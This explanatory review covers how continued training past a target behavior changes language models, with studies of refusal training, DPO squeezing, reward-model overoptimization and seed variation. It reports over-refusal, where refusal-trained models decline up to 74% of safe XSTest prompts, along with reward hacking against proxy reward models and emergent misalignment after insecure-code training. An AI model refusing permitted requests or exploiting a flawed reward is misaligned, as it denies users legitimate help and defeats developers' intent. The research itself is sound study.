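# What continued training after the target behavior is reached does to a model's dispositions

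## What it means to train past the target behavior

Developers turn a raw language model into an assistant by training it further on the behavior they want, such as answering questions, refusing dangerous requests or keeping to a persona. The model often shows this target behavior well before training ends. Overtraining means continuing to train on the same objective after the target behavior has reached the required level on held-out prompts, which the model did not train on. The extra training may have little effect, or it may change the model's dispositions, meaning its tendencies to act in certain ways across situations, including ones the training data never covered.

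In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) describe a run of this kind. They trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, to refuse requests for political propaganda and manipulation. They used about 40,000 such requests, each paired with a refusal, and saved a copy of the model after each of twelve passes through the data. Before training, the model refused 9.47% of held-out requests of this type. After four passes it refused 84.75%, and its share of unsafe answers on three broader collections of harmful prompts had fallen from 26.26% to 0.14%. By then it also refused 74% of the safe prompts in XSTest, which are harmless questions that look dangerous, up from 2% before training.

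Training continued for eight more passes. At the end, the model refused about 84% of the political requests and 70% of the safe ones, averaged over two repeats. The large increase in over-refusal (refusing requests that are safe to answer) therefore came early, along with the target behavior, and the remaining passes left it roughly unchanged. It is harder to tell whether those passes changed something that refusal rates don't measure.

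### The parts of a training run

A language model contains billions of adjustable numbers, its weights, and uses them to compute a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Training changes the weights. The training program takes a batch of examples and computes a loss, a number that is high when the model gives the wanted text a low probability. It then works out the gradient, the direction of change in the weights that would raise the loss fastest, and moves the weights a little way in the opposite direction. One such move is a gradient step. With the letters changed, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Functional Scaling Laws in Kernel Regression*, write it as

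$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k - \eta_k\left(\nabla L(\theta_k) + \xi_k\right)$$

where $\theta_k$ stands for the weights after $k$ steps, $L$ for the average loss, and $\xi_k$ for the noise that comes from looking at one batch instead of all the data. The learning rate $\eta_k$ sets the length of the step. It normally follows a schedule, with a short climb at the start and a long decay afterwards. An epoch is one pass through the training data, and a checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved along the way. A seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices, such as the order of the examples, so a new seed gives a fresh repeat of the same recipe.

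Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce example answers. For a prompt $x$ and an example answer $y^*$ of $T$ tokens, the loss is $-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi_\theta(y^*_t \mid x, y^*_{<t})$, where $\pi_\theta$ is the model's probability for the next token of the example. The loss reaches zero only if all of those probabilities are 1, which is partly why the weights keep changing after the model appears to have learned the behavior. Preference optimization uses comparisons in which people, or a model standing in for them, pick the better of two answers. The developer can fit a reward model to those choices and use reinforcement learning to raise the score it gives the trained model's answers, or train on the pairs directly, as in direct preference optimization (DPO). SFT usually comes first, followed by preference optimization (Lambert, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human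 Feedback*).

Many of the experiments use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and trains a pair of narrow matrices for each chosen layer. The product of each pair is added to that layer's weights. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026), in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, found that LoRA recovered a median 98% of the improvement that full fine-tuning made in held-out loss, while training 3 to 13% as many weights. LoRA's best learning rate was about 33 times higher, so learning rates are not comparable across the two methods.

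The last term is KL divergence, which measures how far the trained model's output probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, usually the model as it stood before this stage of training:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \parallel Q) = \sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

Here $P$ is the new model's distribution and $Q$ is the reference model's. Suppose the reference model opens with a refusal half the time on some prompt. If training raises that to 90%, the KL divergence on this one choice is 0.37; at 99% it is 0.64. A chatbot set to give its most likely answer refuses in both cases, so you can't distinguish the two models by counting refusals.

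### When has a model reached the target?

A developer can declare the target reached when the training loss falls below some threshold, when the score on a held-out task stops rising, or when the rate of the behavior itself (such as the share of harmful prompts refused) levels off. These can happen at quite different points in training. For example, O'Neill and colleagues fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter Qwen and Llama models for commercial tasks on four customer datasets, with separate runs of one, two, four and eight epochs. Loss on unseen examples was lowest at about two epochs and then rose through eight, by 40 to 120% on the harder tasks. Yet the score a judge model gave the answers held steady or rose through eight epochs.

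General instruction-following went its own way. On IFEval, a test with checkable demands about things like format, accuracy fell with more epochs in about half of the combinations of model, method and task. One model scored 0.78 before any fine-tuning, 0.73 after two epochs and 0.34 after eight. Going by held-out loss, a developer would stop at two epochs, and going by the task score there was no reason to stop at all. (The judge is a slightly soft test here, since O'Neill and colleagues had refined the training answers until they passed it.)

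Training can change how a model produces a behavior even when the rate of that behavior stays flat. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) compares public checkpoints of OLMo, an open model, after successive stages of training. Every checkpoint from supervised fine-tuning (SFT) onwards refused nearly all of the selected harmful prompts. The experiment estimated a "refusal direction" for each model from the difference between its average activations on contrasting prompts, then removed that direction from the model's internal activity. This reduced refusals much less at the SFT checkpoint than at the later ones, so something about how the model produced refusals had changed while the refusal rate stayed near 100%. The stages differ in objective, data and history, so the comparison doesn't show which of these caused the change.

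Overfitting differs from overtraining. A model overfits when its loss on unseen examples gets worse, usually while its training loss keeps falling. In the customer-task runs, overfitting began while the judged score was still holding or improving, so a model can overfit before it has finished learning the target behavior. A model can also be overtrained when it has little opportunity to overfit. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) trained models to write insecure code in a single pass through the data, and several had learned nearly all of the skill well before the pass ended.

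"Overtraining" is also an established term for very long pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from trillions of tokens of general text. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, found that OLMo-1B pretrained on 3 trillion tokens did over 2% worse on several standard benchmarks after instruction tuning than the same model pretrained on 2.3 trillion. This finding does not necessarily apply to a model trained on too many refusals, because pretraining has no target behavior to overshoot.

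### Quantities that stand in for training length

Few studies vary training length and nothing else. The number of gradient steps equals epochs times examples divided by batch size, so there are several ways to get "more training", and they do not have the same consequences. Papers on the subject vary at least these:

- Epochs. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) has one of the plainer cases, a method for reducing over-refusal run for one, two, three and five epochs on a small Qwen model. Three epochs worked best; one or two left some over-refusal in place, and five damaged general ability.
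- The number of examples. This adds steps too, but on new material. When O'Neill and colleagues replaced repeated passes over 5,000 examples with the same number of steps on 10,000 fresh ones, held-out loss fell in all twelve comparisons, by 16% on average.
- The share of safety data in the mix. López-Ávila and colleagues added about 5,000 benign political prompts to their refusal data, and at the same epoch the refusal of benign prompts near the boundary dropped from 32.94% to 4.16%. Anyone who compared these two models without knowing about the data could easily credit the gap to training length.
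- The learning rate, together with the batch size.
- Distance moved under a reward model, which researchers measure as KL divergence from the starting model. Two reinforcement learning runs with equal step counts can travel very different distances. Lambert cites a 2022 experiment by Bai and colleagues, who fitted two reward models to separate halves of a preference dataset and trained against one of them. After about 150,000 training samples, gains on that one stopped carrying over to the other.

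The learning rate is the easiest of these to confuse with training length. Each step moves the weights by an amount proportional to $\eta_k$, so the amount of training is better measured by the accumulated step size $\sum_k \eta_k$ than by the number of steps. Li and colleagues derived this for kernel regression, a setting simple enough for exact analysis, and found that the resulting law also fitted loss curves from pretraining language models of 0.1 to 1 billion parameters. Doubling the learning rate lets a run make roughly the same progress in half as many steps, but it also makes the run noisier, because in their analysis the strength of the noise depends on the learning rate divided by the batch size.

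The political refusal run trained for twelve epochs over 40,000 examples in batches of eight, or about 60,000 steps. Its learning rate peaked at $10^{-5}$ and averaged about half of that, so the learning rates added over all steps come to roughly 0.3. O'Neill and colleagues trained the same Qwen3-8B with LoRA at $10^{-3}$, the rate they recommend, and a single epoch over 5,000 examples in batches of eight comes to about the same sum. The comparison is rough because both groups used AdamW, which rescales the step for each weight, while the theory covers plain gradient descent. Still, the run involved a good deal less training than "twelve epochs" suggests. The training was also concentrated early in the run because the learning rate decayed. On a standard cosine schedule that ends at zero, the first four epochs contribute about 54% of the sum and the last four about 7%, so the flat stretch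 at the end is weaker evidence than its length suggests.

A higher learning rate can also do damage that the epoch count doesn't reflect. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (Joshi, Srebro and Malach, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on a tool-use task and compared a higher learning rate and batch size with a lower setting of both. Averaged over three seeds, the lower setting scored 1.03 percentage points less on the new task and 9.27 points more on a suite of earlier abilities. O'Neill and colleagues found a similar effect in a single comparison of two eight-epoch runs. The run with a constant learning rate ended with nearly the same held-out loss as the run with a decaying rate, but its IFEval accuracy was 0.15, compared with 0.39. Some of the damage that appears to come from long training may come from keeping the learning rate high.

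### Four suspected effects

Over-refusal is the most familiar worry. A model that has seen thousands of refusals may come to refuse anything that resembles a harmful request.

Hardened confidence is harder to spot. Further training can push probability towards answers the model already gives, as in the example of 90% and 99%. Its answers then vary less, and its stated or implied confidence stops matching how often it is right.

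A narrow trait may also spread. The insecure-code experiments looked for emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow bad behavior leads to harmful or deceptive answers on unrelated subjects. In the runs where misalignment emerged, the models had acquired an average of 93% of the coding skill by the last checkpoint before it appeared.

Lambert writes that models that have already had a lot of post-training can be much harder to change, for instance to correct over-refusal, and that starting again from the pretrained model is often better. This is practical advice from someone who trains models, and it doesn't establish whether the difficulty comes from the length of the training or its content.

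### What a clean test needs

An effect counts as an effect of overtraining only if it grows after the model reaches the target. Showing that takes several checkpoints from one run, with at least one from before that point and a few from after it. Comparing only the start and finish can miss changes that later reverse. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models on ordinary tasks for five epochs. Harmful answers generally became more common in the first two epochs and then rarer again, while task accuracy kept rising. Both of their 8-billion-parameter models finished about as safe as they had started. Comparing checkpoints is complicated by the fact that each is at a different point on the learning-rate schedule. Springer and colleagues had this problem with public pretraining checkpoints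 and avoided it by training small models from scratch, each with a complete schedule. The same remedy works for fine-tuning but requires more runs.

A control has to go through the same training on neutral data, because fine-tuning on almost anything disturbs a model somewhat. Schreiber and Goldstein trained every model on secure code as well as on insecure code and counted only the difference between the two as emergent misalignment. They also saved a checkpoint every few steps and tested each for coding skill and misalignment. This makes their design about the best available, but they used only two seeds per model, and results differed between seeds. For Qwen3-235B, the last checkpoint without significant misalignment came at step 24 on one seed, with 96.6% of the skill learned, and at step 12 on the other, with 75.1%. Three of the twelve open models showed the effect on only one seed.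 In the political refusal experiments, XSTest results for the same recipe at the same epoch differed by as much as 8 percentage points between seeds, so the drop from 74% to 70% could be due to seed variation alone.

Finally, the tests have to cover unwanted behavior as well as wanted behavior. *C-ΔΘ* (2026) reports a baseline in which six models were each trained for four epochs on about 700 refusals and no benign examples, separately for five categories of harm. In all thirty cases, the trained models refused 93 to 100% of harmful prompts, but they also refused between 18.6 and 99.2% of benign ones. All of them would have passed a test suite made only of harmful prompts. The scoring also needs checking. Some of the models that Vishnubhotla and colleagues fine-tuned on multiple-choice questions answered safety prompts with a single letter, and the automatic judge labeled many of those letters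 unsafe.

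## Why weights keep changing after the behavior is learned

Supervised fine-tuning has no built-in stopping point because its cross-entropy loss reaches zero only when the model is completely certain of the target output.

### A toy case: refuse or answer

Suppose a model sees one harmful prompt and can only refuse it or answer it. Let $p$ be the probability of refusal and $z = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$ the log-odds, so $z = 0$ at even odds and $z = 4.6$ at $p = 0.99$. Training toward refusal minimizes $-\log p$. The gradient of that loss with respect to $z$ is $-(1-p)$, so each step raises $z by an amount proportional to $1-p$. As $p$ rises, $1-p$ shrinks from 0.5 at even odds to 0.01 at $p = 0.99$, and it keeps shrinking without ever reaching zero.

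In the simplest version, training acts on $z$ directly at a rate of 1, so $dz/dt = 1-p$. Starting from even odds, the time needed to reach a given $z$ is

$$t = z + e^{z} - 1$$

If someone then trains the model to answer the prompt instead, $z$ falls at the rate $p$, and the model returns to even odds after time $z + 1 - e^{-z}$, where $z$ is the value at the start of this retraining.

| Refusal probability reached | Time to reach it from 0.5 | Time for opposing training to return it to 0.5 |
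|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10.2 | 3.1 |
| 0.99 | 102.6 | 5.6 |
| 0.999 | 1,004.9 | 7.9 |

Raising the probability of refusal, $p$, from 99% to 99.9% leaves the most likely answer unchanged. It takes about ten times as much training in total and adds only 2.3 units of resistance. Training toward refusal is so much slower than training against it because each update toward refusal scales with the small remainder $1-p$, while each opposing update scales with $p$ and so is close to full strength from the first step.

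*The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) proves a similar result for linear classifiers with many weights, trained on many examples that a flat boundary can separate perfectly. No finite weights minimize the loss. As training time $t$ grows, the loss falls roughly as $1/t$ and the weights grow as $\log t$.

When a classifier has many weights, continued training can change its decisions as well as its confidence. Its decision on a new example depends on the direction of the weight vector, which settles very slowly, typically with an error that shrinks like $1/\log t$. The boundary therefore keeps moving long after the classifier gets every training example right, as *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2018) points out. The examples closest to the boundary determine most of this late movement, because those the classifier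 is already sure of contribute almost nothing to the gradient. In safety training, the closest examples would be the harmful prompts that the model found hardest to refuse.

Weight changes late in training aren't necessarily bad. Soudry and colleagues offer them as a reason why long training can keep improving a classifier even while its loss on unseen examples gets worse. That loss can rise simply because the classifier becomes more confident about the examples it gets wrong.

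A language model is not a linear classifier, but *Over-Alignment vs Over-Fitting* (Yeom, Ha and Lee, 2026) partly connects the two by studying small two-layer networks. In the regime it analyzes, the neurons first settle into particular directions, and the network then behaves approximately like a linear model whose margin keeps growing. We can only guess whether the late part of a fine-tuning run looks like this.

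If continued training does strengthen the behavior further, the effect should usually be small. In the twelve-epoch political refusal run, about 54% of the accumulated learning rate came in the first four epochs. Under the logarithmic rule, the other eight epochs would add $\log(1/0.54)$, or about 0.6, to the log-odds of refusal. That would raise a 99% probability of refusal to roughly 99.5%.

However, the run used AdamW, which divides each weight's step by a running average of that weight's recent gradient sizes. In the toy case, with one prompt and one adjustable number, this division cancels most of the shrinkage in the gradients. The log-odds then climb at a nearly constant rate, and undoing the training takes roughly as long as the training did. A real run should fall between this case and plain gradient descent, since thousands of examples share the weights and some still produce large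 gradients. The claim that ten times the training adds little resistance is therefore well supported for plain gradient descent, but much less so for AdamW, the optimizer people use in practice.

### How training on one prompt changes the answers to others

In a real model the same weights serve every prompt. Ren and Sutherland (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, worked out what a single gradient step on one prompt does to the model's answers elsewhere. If the step trains the model on prompt $x_u$ with answer $y_u$, the change in its probabilities on some other prompt $x_o$ is approximately

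$$\Delta \log \pi(y \mid x_o) \approx -\eta \, A(x_o)\, K(x_o, x_u)\, G(x_u, y_u)$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. $G$ is the gap between the model's current probabilities and the wanted answer, the general version of $1-p$. $K$ measures how similar the two prompts are from the model's point of view, by multiplying together the gradients that they produce. Two prompts can look quite different to a person and still have a large $K$, if changing the same weights would change both answers. $A$ accounts for the fact that probabilities have to sum to 1, so raising one answer lowers others.

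For a refuse-or-answer choice, let $k$ be the similarity between the two prompts divided by the harmful prompt's similarity to itself. Whenever training on the harmful prompt raises the log-odds of refusing it, the log-odds of refusing the other prompt therefore rise by $k$ times as much.

To extend the toy case, suppose a safe prompt has similarity $k = 0.8$ to the harmful one, and the model starts out refusing it about 2% of the time. When refusal of the harmful prompt has risen from 50% to 99%, refusal of the safe one has reached 42%. When the harmful prompt reaches 99.9%, the safe one is at 82%. Refusal of the safe prompt almost doubles while behavior on the harmful prompt hardly changes. This is about the cleanest way overtraining could produce over-refusal, but it rests on the generous assumptions that the model gets ten times the training and that the data contains no safe examples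 to pull the other way.

*Discern Truth from Falsehood* applies the decomposition to real safety training. It fine-tuned Qwen and Llama models on 20,000 ordinary instructions plus 1,000 harmful prompts with refusals, and tracked $K$ between three groups of 25 prompts (harmful, safe but harmful-looking, and ordinary). The similarity between the harmful prompts and their safe look-alikes started high and stayed fairly stable. Refusals of both kinds of prompt rose together.

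The tendency to refuse also spread somewhat to prompts with nothing suspicious about them. The probability that the smallest Qwen model would refuse a question about how hurricanes form reached about 10% in the early and middle parts of training, though the model would still normally answer. This is only one prompt, however, and the analysis covers only the first token of each answer, on the grounds that this token largely determines whether a refusal follows.

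If $K$ stays constant, stopping training earlier reduces refusal of safe look-alikes only by also reducing refusal of harmful prompts. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* therefore adds a stage before safety training that pushes the model's internal representations of the two groups apart, which should lower $K$. Over-refusal fell on the benchmarks, as this explanation predicts. But the added stage trained on 250 safe look-alikes from XSTest, which was also one of the five over-refusal tests, so the other four are better evidence.

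The decomposition also applies to different answers to the same prompt. Ren's doctoral thesis, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), builds on the paper with Sutherland and describes experiments on Pythia and Qwen1.5 models with 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters. Ren trained the models for several epochs on 5,000 prompts, each with an example answer, and tracked the probability they assigned to various other answers for 500 of those prompts.

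The example answers became steadily more likely, and scrambled versions of them became less likely from the start. Rephrasings became more likely at first and then less likely. Early in training, a rephrasing gains probability because it is similar to the trained answer. As the gap $G$ closes, this effect fades, and the downward pressure from probabilities having to sum to 1 outweighs it. More training can therefore first spread a behavior to other wordings and then narrow it to the exact wording of the examples.

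Only answers that belonged to a different prompt in the training set kept becoming more likely on the wrong prompt throughout training. Ren suggests this as an explanation for one kind of hallucination, in which a model gives a phrase it learned in another context. Stock refusals look like an extreme case, because thousands of training prompts share nearly the same refusal, and each makes that wording more likely on every prompt. If so, refusals should keep spreading after ordinary answers have begun to narrow, although Ren's experiments did not test refusals separately.

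### How long preference training can lower the preferred answer

DPO trains on pairs of answers, raising the probability of the preferred answer and lowering that of the rejected one. The same factor scales both changes. It shrinks as the model separates the pair more clearly than the reference model does but, like $1-p$, never reaches zero. Lowering the rejected answer's probability also brings a complication that plain supervised fine-tuning doesn't have.

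Suppose a model has four possible answers, with probabilities of 80%, 15%, 4% and 1%, and training pushes down the last one. With a step size of 1, the update lowers that answer's score by 0.99. It also raises every other answer's score by that answer's current probability, so the other three scores rise by 0.80, 0.15 and 0.04. The resulting probabilities are 89.0%, 8.7%, 2.1% and 0.2%. Although the rejected answer had only 1% to lose, the top answer gained nine percentage points and the middle two each lost almost half of their probability.

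Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. If the preferred answer is in the middle of the probability range, making the rejected answer less likely can make the preferred one less likely too. The effect is strongest when the rejected answer is already improbable, and long DPO training makes it so.

In DPO, each downward push on a rejected answer comes with an upward push on the preferred one, but Ren's thesis explains that this doesn't fully cancel the squeezing. Exact cancellation requires both pushes to have the same strength and apply at the same point in the text, and the two answers share the same preceding text only until they first differ. When Ren tested this by training a tiny model with a 16-token vocabulary on paired sequences, the model's probabilities still piled up on a few tokens.

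Results from larger models were consistent with this. After ten epochs of supervised fine-tuning, Ren continued with DPO, and the probabilities of both the preferred and the rejected answers eventually fell. The probability moved to the sequence formed by the model's most likely token at each position, which isn't necessarily a good answer or even grammatical. Some models ended up repeating the same phrases.

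An intervention gives somewhat stronger evidence. Ren first trained a model on both the preferred and the rejected answers, so that the rejected ones would be less improbable when DPO began. Before DPO, two judge models chose the modified version over the ordinary one about 47% of the time. After four epochs of DPO, ChatGPT chose the modified version in 69% of comparisons and Claude in 60%. After six epochs, the figures were 67% and 54%. Less squeezing would explain the gain, but the wider variety of answers in the first stage might also explain it.

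More recent papers take the effect as established and look for its cause. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) traces it to errors that grow fastest in directions where the loss curves steeply, and proposes an optimizer that avoids those directions. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) extends the analysis to models that handle images, and attributes the effect to rejected answers that the model can already easily tell apart from preferred ones. In both explanations, the practical problem is that training keeps lowering the probability of answers the model would hardly ever give.

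However, a falling probability for the preferred answer is not in itself a sign of damage. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) point out that DPO usually starts from a model already trained on the preferred answers, so any movement away from that starting point tends to make those answers less likely. In their experiments, answer quality at first improved as the preferred answers lost probability and only later got worse, so it matters how far the probability has fallen.

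### When the reward is slightly wrong

Reinforcement learning against a reward model adds another problem, because the score that training pushes up only approximates what people want. Part of the error comes from the reward model's own training, which also uses cross-entropy, this time on people's choices between pairs of answers.

*Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) gives an example with three answers whose true rewards are 1, 0 and 0. People compare the first answer with the second 1,000 times, but compare the first with the third only once. Choices are noisy, so the third answer wins that comparison with probability 0.27. If it does, the reward model can keep lowering its loss by widening the third answer's lead over the first without limit. A language model that maximizes this reward will settle on the third answer, even though its true reward is 0.

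This is the same as the toy case, but with a reward gap in place of log-odds. The error is modest after a short training run and grows if training continues. To fix this, Zhu and colleagues replace the all-or-nothing labels with softer ones, which they update from the model's own predictions during training.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reports the classic measurements of what happens next. Human ratings were too expensive to collect in the quantity needed, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters and called its score the gold reward. They labeled 100,000 comparisons with this model and trained smaller proxy reward models on most of the labels. Then they optimized GPT-3-era language models against the proxies and tracked the gold reward. It rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score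 continued to rise.

For reinforcement learning, a simple formula fitted the gold reward:

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$$

Here $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are coefficients fitted to the data. Setting the derivative $\alpha - \beta - \beta\log d$ to zero gives the peak:

$$d^{*} = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$$

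For example, with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.4$, the gold reward peaks at about 1.8 when $d^{*} = e^{1.5} \approx 4.5$, which is a KL divergence of about 20. It falls back to zero, the starting model's level, at a KL divergence of about 148.

The formula also shows how much gain is lost by missing the peak. At a distance of $c$ times $d^{*}$, the model gets a fraction $c(1-\log c)$ of the best possible gain, whatever $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are. That fraction is 85% at half the ideal distance, 61% at twice the ideal distance, and zero at about 2.7 times. Without a KL penalty, Gao and colleagues found that KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so $d$ grew roughly in proportion to training length. If that holds throughout a run, a developer who is unsure where the peak is loses less by stopping too early than by stopping too late by the same factor.

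The formula was fitted to data without a theory behind it, and it fails very near the starting point, where it implies an infinitely steep rise. Gao and colleagues show that if the proxy were the gold reward plus well-behaved independent noise, the gold reward would grow more slowly than the proxy but would never fall. The observed decline in gold reward suggests that optimization finds answers on which the proxy is wrong in a more systematic way.

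#### What a KL penalty does

Developers commonly subtract a penalty from the reward, proportional to the KL divergence from a reference model. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still presents this as the typical setup. In theory the penalty gives training a stopping point, which supervised fine-tuning lacks. If the penalty has weight $\lambda$, the best policy's refusal log-odds equal the reference model's plus $1/\lambda$ times the reward gap between refusing and answering, so an error in the reward gap shifts the stopping point. With a reward gap of 2 and $\lambda = 0.5$, a model that starts at even odds should end at about 98% refusal and stay there.

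Gao and colleagues found that the penalty had no benefit over stopping earlier. At any given KL divergence, runs with a penalty had a higher proxy score than runs without one, but no higher gold reward. They warned that this result might be sensitive to their training settings.

In *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025), training Pythia models with a well-tuned KL penalty stayed stable, while training that rewarded varied answers without tying the model to a reference often over-optimized. This conflicts with the earlier findings less than it first appears to, because the penalty worked by keeping the model close to where it started, as stopping early does. The results differ more seriously on model size. Gao and colleagues found that language models of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence. In the Pythia runs without a reference model, a divergence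 that did no immediate harm at 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters was accompanied by severe over-optimization at 2.8 billion. It therefore seems unlikely that one KL limit would be safe for all models.

#### Direct methods and newer tests

DPO has the same problem, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, and had GPT-4 compare the summaries with those in the dataset. Quality again rose and then fell as KL divergence grew. When the KL constraint was loose, most of the 6.9-billion-parameter runs peaked about a quarter of the way through a single epoch, so repeated passes over the same data can't explain their decline.

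The formula from reinforcement learning also fitted these results, although a quadratic curve in $d$ fitted them about equally well. IPO, a related method, showed little or no over-optimization in the largest model. The decline is therefore common in direct methods, but the choice of loss affects how soon it occurs.

The most up-to-date retest is by Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. They used a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. In their law the gain grows as

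$$\sqrt{\min(\log M, K)}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons behind the reward model and $K$ is the allowed KL divergence. Moving further from the reference model helps only until $K$ reaches about $\log M$, give or take a constant. Ten times as much preference data therefore justifies about 2.3 more units of KL divergence, which is not a lot.

This law fitted their results closely, with $R^2$ between 97% and 99%. But they varied the amount of data and the strength of selection rather than running reinforcement learning for longer, and their procedures chose or reweighted answers that a fixed model had already produced. The study supports the idea of a limit set by the data, but it does not show how quickly a model deteriorates when its weights keep changing beyond that limit.

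*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that retraining the reward model on updated human judgments slows over-optimization, though each round helps less. Training longer on the same judgments doesn't seem to help. In one check, Gao and colleagues trained a reward model for four epochs instead of one and saw no change in the eventual gold reward, whereas four times as much data improved it substantially.

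### Where the predictions conflict

The accounts differ most clearly on late training. In the log-odds account, each further step has less effect than the one before, so late checkpoints should look more and more alike. Under Gao's law, however, each further unit of distance after the peak lowers gold reward by more than the last. Both could be true, since one describes supervised fine-tuning and the other describes optimization against a flawed reward. A long flat stretch in a supervised run is therefore not evidence that a reinforcement learning run of the same length will be stable.

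They also make different predictions about safe prompts that look harmful. If the effect depends on similarity between prompts, every increase in the log-odds of refusing harmful prompts should also raise the log-odds of refusing the safe ones. Under squeezing, the model would tend to become more certain to refuse borderline prompts it already usually refuses, and more certain to answer those it usually answers. Average refusal rates could then stay the same while behavior on individual prompts became more extreme. To tell the two explanations apart, an experimenter would need refusal probabilities for individual safe prompts at several late checkpoints, ideally from both supervised and DPO runs.

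KL divergence would help little here. For a single choice that starts at even odds, it rises only from 0.64 at 99% refusal to 0.69 at 99.9%, and it cannot exceed $\log 2$, which is also about 0.69. The last stretch of the toy case therefore uses little of a KL budget, even though it takes nine tenths of the training and can raise refusal of a safe look-alike from 42% to 82%.

Predictions about undoing the behavior conflict too. The time needed to reverse it grows only with the logarithm of the earlier training time under plain gradient descent, but could grow almost in proportion to it under an optimizer like AdamW. The elasticity theorem, which concerns how models revert toward the behavior of the larger dataset they were trained on earlier, suggests instead that models trained on the new behavior for longer lose it faster.

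## Experiments that train longer on refusals

To check these predictions on real models, researchers need to count both harmful answers and refusals of safe requests at each checkpoint. If they counted only harmful answers, a model that refused everything would score perfectly, and if they counted only refusals of safe requests, so would a model that answered everything.

### How researchers measure over-refusal

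The usual test is XSTest, a hand-written set of 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones. A typical safe prompt asks how to kill a Python process, where "kill" just means stopping a program. The over-refusal rate is the share of safe prompts that a model refuses, so each refusal adds 0.4 percentage points. For a rate near 70%, the choice of prompts alone gives a margin of error of about ±6 percentage points.

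OR-Bench is much larger than XSTest, with about 80,000 prompts in its main set and about 1,300 in a hard subset. A language model wrote the prompts starting from toxic words, and several other models checked that they were safe. The two benchmarks can produce very different refusal rates for the same model. In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, Qwen2.5-7B refused 34% of the safe XSTest prompts after ordinary safety fine-tuning, but 66% of those from OR-Bench.

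Scoring adds more uncertainty. Some studies search answers for phrases like "I cannot", while others ask a judge model whether each answer is a refusal. *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* (Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna, 2026) had two people label 300 answers, and its judge model agreed with the final human labels 88.7% of the time. On a balanced part of that sample, the judge counted refusals for 16.7% of benign prompts, while the people counted 23.3%. A gap of a few points between two studies' refusal rates could easily come from scoring.

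A model can fail to refuse a harmful prompt without giving a harmful answer. Of the 44 audited answers to harmful prompts that weren't effective refusals, 25 were harmful. The rest were partial refusals, confused replies or safe redirections. Some studies therefore use one judge to detect refusals and another to detect unsafe content.

### Twelve epochs of political refusals

The political refusal run is the longest of these experiments. López-Ávila and colleagues trained on refusals that Qwen3-8B had itself written when instructed to refuse, and checked most of them with a judge model. By the fourth epoch unsafe answers had almost disappeared, but over-refusal on XSTest had reached 74%.

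The unsafe-answer rate comes from three benchmarks of general harm, which don't test political persuasion, so it fell almost to zero only because refusals spread well beyond the training topic. The refusals of safe prompts presumably come from the same spread, so an assessment of the training should count both effects.

Eight more epochs of training on refusals changed little. The unsafe-answer rate ended at 0.21%, and the two seeds finished about 3 points apart on XSTest. Across five runs trained only on refusals, the gap in unsafe-answer rate between a run's highest and lowest epochs averaged 0.55 points. This fits the log-odds account, in which each later step has less effect. However, the first checkpoint came after about 5,000 gradient steps, which is probably too late to show whether over-refusal began before, with or after the target behavior.

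#### Adding benign examples

The later epochs mattered much more when the data also included benign prompts. One recipe added 5,000 examples from the SafeChain dataset, with answers from an outside model. The model trained this way refused 25.2% of the safe XSTest prompts after four epochs and 13.2% after twelve. Repeats of the same recipe differed by at most 8 points on XSTest, so the 12-point drop is probably real.

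In several runs, later checkpoints over-refused less but gave more harmful answers, though not at every epoch. Across twelve runs with SafeChain data, the gap between a run's highest and lowest unsafe-answer rates averaged 11 points, about twenty times the variation in the refusal-only runs.

The two rates may have moved in opposite directions because of how these runs treated benign examples. Refusals used the ordinary supervised loss, but benign examples used a penalty on KL divergence from the original model. The penalty starts at zero because the model hasn't moved yet, so the refusals dominate early training. Once the model has mostly learned them, their gradients shrink, and the penalty can pull the model partway back toward its original behavior, which included few refusals of safe prompts and quite a lot of unsafe answers. The experiments did not isolate this cause.

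The table compares several recipes after twelve epochs. "Near the boundary" refers to 1,539 benign political questions, each paired with a request on the same subject that the model should refuse. For example, a question about the Australian Border Force's role in a refugee policy is paired with a request to condemn the agency's work as malicious.

| Training data | Political requests refused | Benign questions near the boundary refused | Safe XSTest prompts refused | Unsafe answers |
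|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals only | 83.6% | 63.6% | 70.0% | 0.2% |
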